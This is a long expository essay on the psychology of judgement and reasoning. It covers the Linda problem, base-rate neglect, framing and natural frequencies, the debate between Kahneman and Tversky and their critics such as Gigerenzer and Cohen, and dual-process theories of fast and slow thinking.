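Kahneman and Tversky attributed many such errors to a few heuristics. They explained the Linda problem by representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it fits a description or stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so the longer statement seems more likely.

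In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance, to explain base-rate neglect. They told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. One sketch, of a man called Jack who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, was meant to sound like an engineer. The two groups gave nearly the same probability that he was one, although by Bayes's rule their answers should have differed. If the sketch fits engineers four times as often as lawyers, for example, the probability is 63 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second. Another sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue about his job, so the right answers were 30 and 70 per cent, but the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent.

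Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other people, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median of 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

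Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 per cent when it landed on 65. This difference shows an error whatever the true percentage was, because the wheel carried no information about the United Nations.

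Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a commentary on their 1996 exchange, considers vagueness Gigerenzer's strongest argument against heuristics like these. This argument is weaker against the explanation of the Linda problem, because Tversky and Kahneman measured representativeness separately. They asked 88 students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group. The ranking almost matched other people's ranking of the statements by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. The explanation is less good at predicting when people will use the heuristic. Most Stanford students thought a weight of 124 to 125 pounds more representative of women at their university than a weight above 135 pounds, yet most of another group correctly judged that more women were in the heavier range.

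### The same outcome in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option.

A second group saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 per cent chose the gamble.

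If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two groups were choosing between the same outcomes. Either choice can be reasonable, because both programmes save 200 people on average and expected utility theory allows people to like or dislike risk. But the theory assigns utility to outcomes, however they are described, so a person's preference shouldn't change with the wording. Psychologists call such a change a framing effect.

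### Counting people instead of using percentages

Tversky and Kahneman found that the conjunction fallacy became much rarer when they asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. They asked students to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. The error rate dropped to 25 per cent when the survey had 100 men and students estimated how many fell into each group. It fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate first how many men were over 55.

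In 1988 the German psychologist Klaus Fiedler made the same change to the Linda problem. He asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the error rate fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, thought that such questions removed the fallacy completely, but Kahneman disagreed. Hertwig also suspected that some people had understood "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. In 2001 the two published experiments they had designed together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for numbers of people did not by itself eliminate the error. The error disappeared when they also removed the irrelevant statements from the list and used clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists". Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on these results but still interpreted them differently.

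People's answers improved most on the medical problem. Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby rewrote it so that one in every 1,000 Americans had the disease, the test detected every case, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people also tested positive. They then asked how many of the people who tested positive would have the disease. Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, report that 76 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 18 per cent at Harvard.

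Besides replacing percentages with counts, the new version filled both gaps in the original question by explaining what a false positive was and making clear that the test missed nobody. The jump from 18 to 76 per cent therefore overstates the effect of using counts alone.

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made a broader comparison in 1995, using 15 problems. They gave the information either as probabilities or as natural frequencies, which are counts like those a doctor might collect by seeing one patient after another. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 per cent.

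Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby gave an evolutionary explanation. They argued that our minds should handle counts better because our ancestors learned about risks by counting events and never saw a percentage. But counts also make the calculation easier. With natural frequencies, a person only has to divide the number of sick people who test positive by the number of people who test positive overall, whereas probabilities first have to be multiplied by base rates. Both explanations predict the improvement.

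Later results are more modest. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that, on average, about 4 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. A preregistered trial with medical and psychology students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared natural frequencies with an odds-based format that some doctors recommend. It found 36 per cent of answers correct with natural frequencies and 22 per cent with the odds-based format, though the difference was not clear among the psychology students.

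### Repeating the experiments

The classic results on judgement have mostly held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many other well-known findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Framing again changed people's choices in the disease problem, but the effect was about half as large as in 1981. Anchoring was, if anything, stronger than in the original experiments, which had asked for estimates such as the height of Mount Everest.

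The evidence is more mixed for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-averse person might refuse an even chance of winning €15 or losing €10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which people showed no loss aversion, either when they faced gains and losses repeatedly or when they made a single choice with little at stake. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues, which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles, found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average. Both findings can be true, because people may still treat losses and gains alike in some situations.

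## When people break a norm, is the fault in the person or in the norm?

Suppose a doctor answers the Harvard question about a positive test for a rare disease with the popular 95 per cent instead of the standard 2 per cent. She may be bad at reasoning about probability, but *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) lists four other explanations.

A person who ignores the base rate may have made a passing slip, perhaps because she was tired. The calculation may have been too hard for her to do in her head. The psychologists may have applied the wrong norm, if there is some reason to ignore the base rate in a case like this. Or she may have misunderstood the term "false-positive rate" and correctly answered a different question.

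If the doctor took the test again next week, she would probably not repeat a slip, but limited capacity or a misreading would lead her to the same error. Who is at fault also depends on the explanation. Slips and limited capacity are failings in the doctor, though forgivable ones. If the norm is wrong, the experimenter made the mistake, and if the question was unclear, the experimenter is at least partly responsible.

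Stanovich named the positions in this debate according to how they explain errors. Meliorists, such as Kahneman and Tversky, think that many errors reveal real irrationality, which people could reduce by learning to think better. Panglossians, such as Cohen and Gigerenzer, think that people are already rational, and attribute the errors to slips, wrong norms or misunderstandings. Apologists accept the norms but excuse people whose minds are too limited to meet them. The names aren't neutral, since Stanovich is a Meliorist and Dr Pangloss is the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best.

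A determined defender of human rationality can use the four excuses to explain away almost any mistake. Kahneman joked in 1981 that his critics recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

### Cohen's argument from intuition

Cohen's article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences that year tried to show, in advance of any experiment, that ordinary people's basic ability to reason could not be irrational. He first asked where norms come from. Nobody can prove the rules of logic without using logic, and no observation can establish that contradictions are bad. He concluded that norms must rest on ordinary people's intuitions about which particular inferences are acceptable, organised into a consistent system.

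He then compared psychologists with linguists. A linguist works out the grammar of a language from native speakers' judgements about which sentences sound right. Speakers sometimes stumble over their words, but it would be odd to say they were all wrong about the grammar of their own language. In the same way, Cohen thought, a psychologist describing people's underlying competence in reasoning has to rely on their intuitions. Since the norms come from the same intuitions, competence and norm must agree. Any errors in experiments must then come from distraction, lack of education, misleading questions or misapplied norms.

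The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already described how intuitions could support rules. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. For example, someone may believe that whatever has always happened will go on happening. She has woken up every morning of her life, so by this rule she will never die. She will probably restrict the rule. When rules and inferences no longer conflict, they are in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and Goodman thought they needed no further justification.

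Stich and Nisbett (1980) had attacked Goodman's theory a year before Cohen's article appeared, arguing in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* that bad rules can pass his test. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to appear. They bet accordingly, and would probably endorse the principle if asked. Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor, even wrote in a logic textbook in 1874 that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chance of appearing approaches certainty.

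Another of their examples concerns a medical treatment. Of 664 patients who received it, 581 recovered, and of 328 who did not, 287 recovered. The recovery rate was exactly seven in eight in both groups, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Yet many people shown figures like these conclude that it does, because so many of the treated patients recovered, and they are willing to defend the rule behind this conclusion.

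A follower of Goodman could reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agreed that gamblers often change their minds when asked how past throws of a die could affect the next one. But they also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must land heads about half the time in the long run, so a run of heads must be followed by extra tails. The argument is wrong because later tosses dilute the run without having to compensate for it. If ten heads in a row are followed by 1,000 tosses that split evenly, heads make up 510 of the 1,010 tosses, or 50.5 per cent. Still, someone who had never studied statistics might well accept the argument from a professor.

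Stich and Nisbett admitted that they had more evidence that people use bad rules than that people would endorse those rules on reflection. Cohen could also say that only the correct rule would survive enough reflection. But this would weaken his conclusion, because if the norm is what people would accept after much more thought than they usually give, experiments may well show that their ordinary reasoning falls short of it.

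Stich and Nisbett discussed relying on experts' considered judgements instead. They rejected this as a definition, because someone who calls a rule justified when all the experts reject it may be foolish but isn't contradicting himself. They concluded that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Some disputes about reasoning would then have no rational solution, and social power or historical accident would decide them. Their account may describe how people use the word "justified", but it doesn't help decide between Cohen and Kahneman. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (1988), Stich rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a way to choose between different ways of thinking.

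### Can a single event have a probability?

Gigerenzer's challenge was narrower than Cohen's. He questioned whether the laws of probability applied to some of the best-known problems. For a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases, such as how often fifty-year-old male pub owners in Bavaria die in a given year. Linda is one person, who either is or isn't a bank teller. A strict frequentist would say that her being a bank teller has no probability, in which case no judgement about it can break the laws of probability.

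In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky called this approach "far too restrictive" because it leaves out events that are unique for the person concerned. Many important decisions depend on such events. A patient considering an operation, for example, wants to know her own chance of surviving it. Kahneman and Tversky preferred to treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, as Bayesians do. They also accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism".

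In *The rationality wars*, his memoir of the debate, Gigerenzer (2024) says that anyone is free to assign probabilities to single events. He objects to psychologists who impose this view on others, since by their standard some of the most distinguished statisticians of the twentieth century would count as biased. He also notes that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by evidence" in ordinary English, and someone who reads it this way may reasonably rank the feminist bank teller higher.

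Samuels and colleagues doubt that frequentism clears the participants of error. If it is meaningless to ask how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, the right response is "Huh?", as it would be to the question "Is Linda taller than?", so people who give a number have still made a mistake. If they privately thought the question was nonsense, they should have answered more or less at random, but most of them made the same error.

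This doesn't affect Gigerenzer's point about the ordinary meaning of "probable", because people judging plausibility are answering a meaningful question. The point is weaker when people bet. In Tversky and Kahneman's betting version of the problem, most people still chose the longer statement. A bet on the longer statement can win only if a bet on the shorter one would also win, which anyone can see without assigning probabilities.

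Gigerenzer had a stronger case on the problem of the engineers and lawyers. Bayes's rule requires people to use the base rate in this problem only if the personality sketches are drawn at random. Kahneman and Tversky told people the sketches were drawn at random, but had made them up. In 1988 Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the sketches from a real urn, and reported that base-rate neglect largely disappeared. People may therefore understand the rule but not believe what an experimenter tells them about the sample.

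### Who gives the standard answer?

Most of these arguments were about the majority's answer, but Stanovich and West asked whether the minority who gave the standard answer had anything in common. If errors are random slips, a person who makes one on the card task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another task. If errors come from limited capacity, people with more capacity should make fewer. And if the majority has sensibly read a question differently from the experimenter, there is no reason to expect the majority to be less able than the minority.

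Stanovich and West usually measured capacity by total scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam with verbal and mathematical sections. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with good performance in two of their studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The signs for the last three tasks are reversed so that a positive figure always means students with higher SAT scores were closer to the norm.

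| Task | 178 to 184 students | 527 to 529 students |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an argument is valid, whether or not its conclusion is believable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Wason's selection task, with a rule that isn't about permission | 0.39 | not used |
| Prefer statistics to a vivid personal story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judge an argument's quality regardless of one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Judge from a table of figures whether two things are related | not used | 0.24 |
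| Test a hypothesis without changing several factors at once | not used | 0.22 |
| Judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out | not used | 0.17 |
| Judge a bad outcome without being swayed by how easily it might have been avoided | not used | 0.21 |
| All tasks in the larger study combined | not calculated | 0.55 |

One argument from the first task is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk." The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is valid, but many people reject it because they know whales don't walk.

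The results are evidence against random slips as the main explanation. People who scored well on one task tended to score well on others, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, which would not happen if the errors were random.

Limited capacity explains more of the errors, but not all of them. A correlation of 0.55 means that SAT scores account for about 30 per cent of the variation in the combined score. On every task some students with below-average scores gave the standard answer, so it can't have required exceptional ability. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 56 per cent still got the Linda problem wrong and 82 per cent failed a selection task about travel destinations. When Stanovich and West allowed for differences in ability, people who did badly on one task still tended to do badly on others, and the remaining differences were related to how people described their thinking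 styles in questionnaires. They concluded that some people are less rational than others, and not only less able. Since all the participants were university students, limited capacity probably explains more of the errors in the general population.

Two well-known biases, overconfidence in one's answers to factual questions and the false-consensus effect, had little or nothing to do with ability. The false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions. Critics had already argued that psychologists were using the wrong norm for both biases. For instance, it can be reasonable to treat your own opinion as some evidence of what other people think.

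On the Linda problem, however, ability mattered a great deal. Of 150 students, 121 ranked the longer statement as more probable. On average, they scored 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29, a large difference by the usual standards. If the majority were intelligently inferring more than the statements literally said, as their defenders had claimed, it is surprising that more able students were less likely to do so.

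Ability made less difference when people agreed on how to read the problem. On the selection task about destinations, the 17 students who chose the right cards averaged 1,270 on the SAT and the other 197 averaged 1,187. When the rule was about the drinking age, the averages were 1,206 and 1,170. When it was a shop's rule that a manager must approve large sales, the averages were almost the same. Stanovich and West explained this pattern with the theory that people have two kinds of thinking, which lead to the same answer on the drinking problem but different answers when the problem is about letters and numbers.

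### Are able people a guide to what is right?

To draw conclusions about norms from these results, Stanovich and West needed a link between what able people do and what people should do. They took it from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested that people accept a sound principle more readily the better they understand it. Stanovich and West call this the understanding/acceptance principle. Researchers can test it by explaining a norm to people and seeing whether they change their answers, or by checking whether more able and more thoughtful people follow the norm more often.

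Slovic and Tversky had tried explaining with a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. A version with a hundred lottery tickets makes the disagreement clear.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
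| Second choice, option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C, a combination the independence axiom forbids. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so under the axiom they shouldn't affect your preference. Without them, the two choices are identical. Allais thought the common pattern was reasonable, because A guarantees a fortune, while with C you will probably win nothing anyway. Leonard Savage, an American statistician who defended the axiom, at first chose like most people but changed his mind after setting out the tickets in this way.

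Slovic and Tversky gave people Savage's argument for the axiom and Allais's argument against it. The participants found Allais's argument at least as convincing as Savage's, and showed no general tendency to change their choices to fit the axiom. Similar experiments by other researchers had more mixed results. By the understanding/acceptance principle, Slovic and Tversky's result is some evidence against the axiom, which is central to expected utility theory.

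Abler students also departed from the supposed norm on two problems about base rates. One was a version of the Harvard medical question about AIDS, in which students who answered more than 90 per cent had higher SAT scores than those who answered less than 10 per cent. The other concerned a hit-and-run accident. In a certain city 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness who can tell the colours apart 80 per cent of the time says that the cab was Blue. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it was Blue is

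(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

Again, students who answered above 70 per cent, close to the witness's accuracy, were more able than those who answered near 41 per cent. When Stanovich and West explained the standard solutions, people showed no strong tendency to adopt them on either problem.

Stanovich and West took these results as a sign that the norm might be wrong for such problems. This is plausible for the cab problem, because the Green company could own most of the cabs in the city without owning most of the cabs in accidents. The philosopher Isaac Levi had argued in 1983 that using the base rate would be the fallacy.

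It is much harder to believe that the norm is at fault in the AIDS question. The question stated that the person was chosen at random and that the test caught every case, and it explained what a false-positive rate was, so counting patients gives an answer of about 2 per cent, whatever the ablest students think. Stanovich and West mention in a note that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the term "false positive rate", so the abler students may have misunderstood it. The scoring may also have made the other students look better than they were, because any answer below 10 per cent counted as correct, even if a student had just repeated the 5 per cent in the question.

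In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), the psychologists Elqayam and Evans object to the whole method. They argue that Stanovich and West try to derive an "ought" from an "is", a step that many philosophers consider a fallacy. The problem arises when there is more than one possible norm. On the selection task, logic requires people to turn over the A and the 7. But the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that choosing the A and the 3 can make sense for someone who treats the rule as a scientific hypothesis and wants the most informative evidence. Experiments can show which theory better describes what people do, but Elqayam and Evans deny that experiments can show which norm is right, even if the participants are very clever.

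Some researchers recommend that psychologists stop judging reasoning against norms and only describe it. They would still allow statements about what someone must do to reach a goal, just as you can tell a driver to take the second exit without claiming that second exits are good.

One of the replies the journal published, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), objected that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. The child who wrote 23 is an example. Another reply, *A role for normativism* (2011), accepted that some questions call only for description but argued that others need a norm.

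Stanovich and West also assume that people who do well on tests with undisputed answers are more likely to be right about disputed ones. This is a premise about who is a good judge, so their inference doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone and is less crude than the charge suggests. The premise is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to trust a chess master over a beginner about a difficult position. But it gives only evidence, which a direct argument can outweigh, as counting patients does in the AIDS question.

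People with high SAT scores are good at exams, so they may also simply be better at guessing what an examiner wants. Their answers to the Linda problem are therefore better evidence of how the question was meant than of which norm is correct. Nobody seriously doubts that there are at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers. Allais's problem is different because the two sides understand it the same way and disagree about the norm itself.

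### Was there really a war?

Samuels and colleagues thought that the dispute between Kahneman and Tversky's followers and the evolutionary psychologists, among whom they counted Gigerenzer, was mostly an illusion. They separated each side's central claims from its more colourful remarks and argued that the central claims were compatible. Kahneman and Tversky's followers were committed to the view that people often make systematic errors about probability, many of which come from heuristics. The evolutionary psychologists were committed to the view that people often reason well about probability, using mental mechanisms that evolved to handle information such as counts of events.

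The conflict came from stronger statements, such as that people have only faulty heuristics to reason with, or that we need not worry about human rationality. Samuels and colleagues found that neither side needed its stronger statements or had evidence that supported them. Kahneman and Tversky had written that people also use other methods. Gigerenzer had taught doctors to make better diagnoses by converting percentages into counts, which would have been pointless if nothing had been wrong with their earlier answers.

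One question is whether the evolutionary psychologists and Kahneman and Tversky were using different standards. Both sides agreed that people do well on some problems and badly on others, whether judged by the laws of probability or by accuracy. The evolutionary psychologists claimed that our mental mechanisms are accurate with the kind of information our ancestors had, while Kahneman and Tversky studied how people cope with the information they get now.

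According to Samuels and colleagues, the two sides still disagreed about three things: whether problems like the one about engineers and lawyers have a single correct answer, whether heuristics such as representativeness are precise enough to explain anything, and whether single events have probabilities. These disagreements are substantial. For example, if many of the problems have several correct answers, experimenters have counted some good answers as errors, and the two sides disagree about how often people make mistakes.

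In his memoir, Gigerenzer rejects Samuels and colleagues' attempt to settle the dispute. In his view, they treated it as a dispute about how often people depart from logic and probability theory, when it was about whether these are the right standards. This is a little unfair, since they did consider other standards and listed the dispute over single events. But it is a fair description of his own later work, in which he judges reasoning by how well it succeeds in a particular environment. He thinks the classical norms apply only where people know all the possible outcomes in advance, as in a lottery, and that most important decisions aren't like that.

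Gigerenzer also argues that breaking the classical norms seems to do people little harm. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could be turned into a "money pump", who pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. In 2016 he, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies that reported such preferences and found no evidence that anyone had lost money this way. They got the same result for the conjunction fallacy, framing effects and other supposed errors after searching more than a thousand articles. This is a useful challenge to the assumption that incoherence is harmful, but a study that only records answers to a questionnaire can't show how much those answers would harm people elsewhere.

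He thinks psychologists became so pessimistic partly because their methods changed. A 1967 review of 110 studies concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Many of the experiments that support this view used real urns or other random devices and let people learn from experience. In one that Tversky ran as a doctoral student, 24 people each completed 1,000 trials. The later experiments mostly used short written problems that people answered once. By 2020 other authors had cited the 1967 review 479 times and Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 paper more than 15,000 times. This gap in citations needn't be due to bias, since the 1974 paper also offered a new theory, but it helps explain why the earlier results are so little known.

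Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, responds that both sides are wrong to look for a single standard for everything. He traces the conflict to older distinctions, such as Aristotle's between theoretical wisdom, which seeks universal truths, and practical wisdom, which deals with particular situations. Logic, economics and psychology have different purposes, so he thinks each can have its own idea of rationality. This pluralism does not settle particular cases, because someone still has to choose a standard for each. Sometimes the choice makes no difference, as when the doctor tells every patient with a positive result that they are 95 per cent likely to be ill, which breaks the laws of probability and also frightens many healthy people.

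## Are there two kinds of thinking?

In the puzzle about the bat and the ball, the pair costs $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. Writing x for the price of the ball gives the right answer:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05

In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of online workers, 53.2 per cent answered ten cents, 43.5 per cent answered five, and only 3.3 per cent gave any other answer. If people were just bad at arithmetic, their wrong answers would probably vary more. Dual-process theories explain the pattern by supposing that people think in two ways. One way produces "ten cents" almost at once, and the other can work out that the answer is five.

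### From a card puzzle to a bestseller

Wason and Evans proposed an early version of the theory in 1975, after asking people to explain their choices in the selection task. Some people seemed to have picked cards because the rule mentioned them, but they gave logical-sounding reasons for their choices. Wason and Evans suspected that the choices came from one process and that the reasons were made up by another.

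In 1996 the American psychologist Steven Sloman distinguished associative thinking from rule-based thinking and argued that the two can leave a person believing contradictory things at the same time. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, describes something similar. Its writer recognises the puzzle and knows that ten cents is wrong, but still needs about a minute to work out the right answer because the wrong one is so distracting.

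By 1999 there were about a dozen such theories. Stanovich listed them side by side and gave their two halves the neutral names System 1 and System 2. In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick suggested that many biases arise when people answer an easier question instead of a hard one. Frederick later included the bat-and-ball problem in a short quiz called the Cognitive Reflection Test. In 2011 Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the two systems famous.

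### What distinguishes the two types?

Researchers have drawn up long lists of contrasts between the two systems. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) keeps only a few as defining features and treats the rest as features that often, but not always, accompany them.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it, with little use of working memory | Depends on working memory and allows hypothetical thinking |
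| Common but not essential | Fast, unconscious, associative, biased, unrelated to intelligence | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct by the usual norms, related to intelligence |

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, such as two prices they are adding in their heads. Hypothetical thinking also requires keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. Someone who supposes that the ball costs ten cents, to see what follows, must not mistake the supposition for a belief.

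Type 1 processes are a mixed group that includes emotional reactions, learned associations and skills practised until they need no attention. Evans and Stanovich stopped using the names System 1 and System 2 partly because those names suggest that the brain has exactly two systems.

Critics had mostly attacked the long lists of features attributed to each system. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul doubted that these features occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways, but only two of those combinations should exist if there are two systems with opposite features. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that intention, control, awareness and effort often don't occur together. An experienced driver, for example, brakes on purpose but with hardly any effort. In the bat-and-ball problem, people often know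 that they got ten cents by subtracting a dollar from $1.10, so their supposedly intuitive answer isn't always unconscious.

Evans and Stanovich agree that the features don't always occur together. They reply that no theory in psychology could meet such a strict standard, and that two types of thinking need only differ in one essential feature. This answers Keren and Schul well, and Melnikoff and Bargh equally well. But it also means that a quick or mistaken thought isn't necessarily Type 1, though popular accounts often assume it is. To classify a thought, researchers have to find out how much working memory it used, and De Neys (2023) admits in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that there is no agreed number of seconds or amount of mental load at which deliberation begins.

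### How the two types might work together

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all favour what Evans named a default-interventionist theory. On this theory, "ten cents" comes to mind first. If the person feels sure of it, they say it. If they feel unsure, or habitually check their answers, they may start Type 2 reasoning, notice that the total would be $1.20, hold back the first answer and work out a better one. They may also get the sum wrong, or convince themselves that ten cents was right after all.

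In Sloman's theory, the two processes run in parallel, both starting when the person reads the problem. The fast process produces "ten cents" while the slow one is still setting up the sum. When the slow one produces "five cents", the person has two answers and must choose between them. Evans and Stanovich object that, if this were so, the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one, and people would waste scarce working memory on easy questions.

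In a hybrid theory, such as De Neys's, "ten cents" and "five cents" can both come to mind without effort. If one intuition is much stronger than the other, the person gives that answer. If they are about equally strong, the person stops to think.

These theories differ on whether anyone can get the problem right without a chance to reflect. A hybrid theory implies that some people can. Default-interventionist and parallel theories imply that nobody can, because they assume that only Type 2 reasoning can produce "five cents" in problems like this.

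### Belief bias, deadlines and memory loads

Much of the evidence for dual-process theories comes from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, then some vitamin tablets aren't nutritional. Many people reject this valid argument because they don't believe the conclusion. In 1983 Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of four kinds of argument followed from their premises. Evans and Stanovich give the combined results of three experiments.

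| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | Yes | No | 56% |
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes | 71% |
| Some millionaires are not rich people | No | No | 10% |

The premises of the cigarette argument were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes aren't addictive, but every addictive thing could still be a cigarette. Logic did influence people's answers, since on average they accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones. But they accepted believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones.

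In 2005 Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave some people only two seconds to answer such questions. These people made more logical errors than people with unlimited time, and belief had more influence on their answers. De Neys got the same result by making people remember something else while they reasoned. If the restrictions had only made people guess, belief should have mattered less, because a guesser accepts believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often. Such a memory load also made people more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem and to choose the cards that the rule mentions in the selection task.

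However, the effects can be small. In one of the largest studies, published in 2020, M. Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that such restrictions lowered accuracy across many classic problems from 62 to 52 per cent.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think that a single kind of rule-based process can explain all this. Someone judging the vitamin argument might have one rule for accepting what follows from the premises and another for accepting what they already believe. Some rules take more effort than others, and people fall back on the easier ones when they are rushed. Belief bias would then be a conflict between two rules, so it wouldn't be evidence for two kinds of thinking.

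Evans and Stanovich agree that intuition can follow rules, since anything a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense. But they deny that this shows intuition and reflection use the same mechanism. As evidence that the two differ in kind, they cite brain scans in which regions associated with self-control become active when people follow logic that conflicts with their beliefs. They also note that people who solve a problem can usually explain how they did it, whereas Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has explained a wrong answer by saying that the conclusion was believable.

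The experiments with deadlines and memory loads can't settle whether there are two kinds of thinking. A two-second limit will disrupt a three-step rule more than a one-step rule, even if the same mechanism applies both. People's explanations of their answers are better evidence that some thinking is hidden from them, but they don't support a neat division, because many people can say exactly how they got ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

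### Right from the start

*Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, found that people who correctly answered "five cents" to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than those who answered "ten cents". This fits the default-interventionist theory, but it doesn't show that the slower people thought of ten cents first. They might have done the calculation straight away.

To find out, researchers ask people to answer each problem twice. In *Adieu Bias*, participants briefly see a grid of nine squares with dots in four of them, and have to remember the pattern. They have three seconds to answer a problem about base rates, and then pick out the pattern from four choices. Finally, they see the problem again and answer it with no time limit.

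In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) used this method with syllogisms (short arguments like the one about vitamins) and with problems about base rates. In one example, there are 1,000 people at an event. Five are boxers and almost all the others are IT technicians. If someone there is strong, is that person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? Most people say a boxer. But even if all the boxers are strong and only one technician in 50 is, there will be about 20 strong technicians and five strong boxers.

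If the default-interventionist theory is right, people should usually answer wrongly at first, then either stay wrong or correct themselves after reflection. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people were wrong both times in about half of cases and corrected themselves in only 10 per cent. They were right both times in around 30 per cent, so about three in four of those who ended up with the right answer had given it at first.

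Bago and De Neys ran four experiments to rule out the possibility that these people were deliberating quickly. In one they only told participants to be quick, in another they set a deadline, in a third they added a memory load, and in the last they used both the deadline and the load. If the early right answers had come from quick deliberation, they should have become rarer as deliberating became harder, but the results hardly changed. A guesser would also be right half the time when there are two possible answers, but people gave the early right answers with high confidence, which is unusual for a guess.

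*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) repeated the bat-and-ball problem in seven studies. Again, many of the people who answered correctly after reflection had already done so under time pressure and a memory load. However, they often struggled to justify their first answer until they had time to think. Reflection seems to have helped them check and defend an answer more than it helped them find it.

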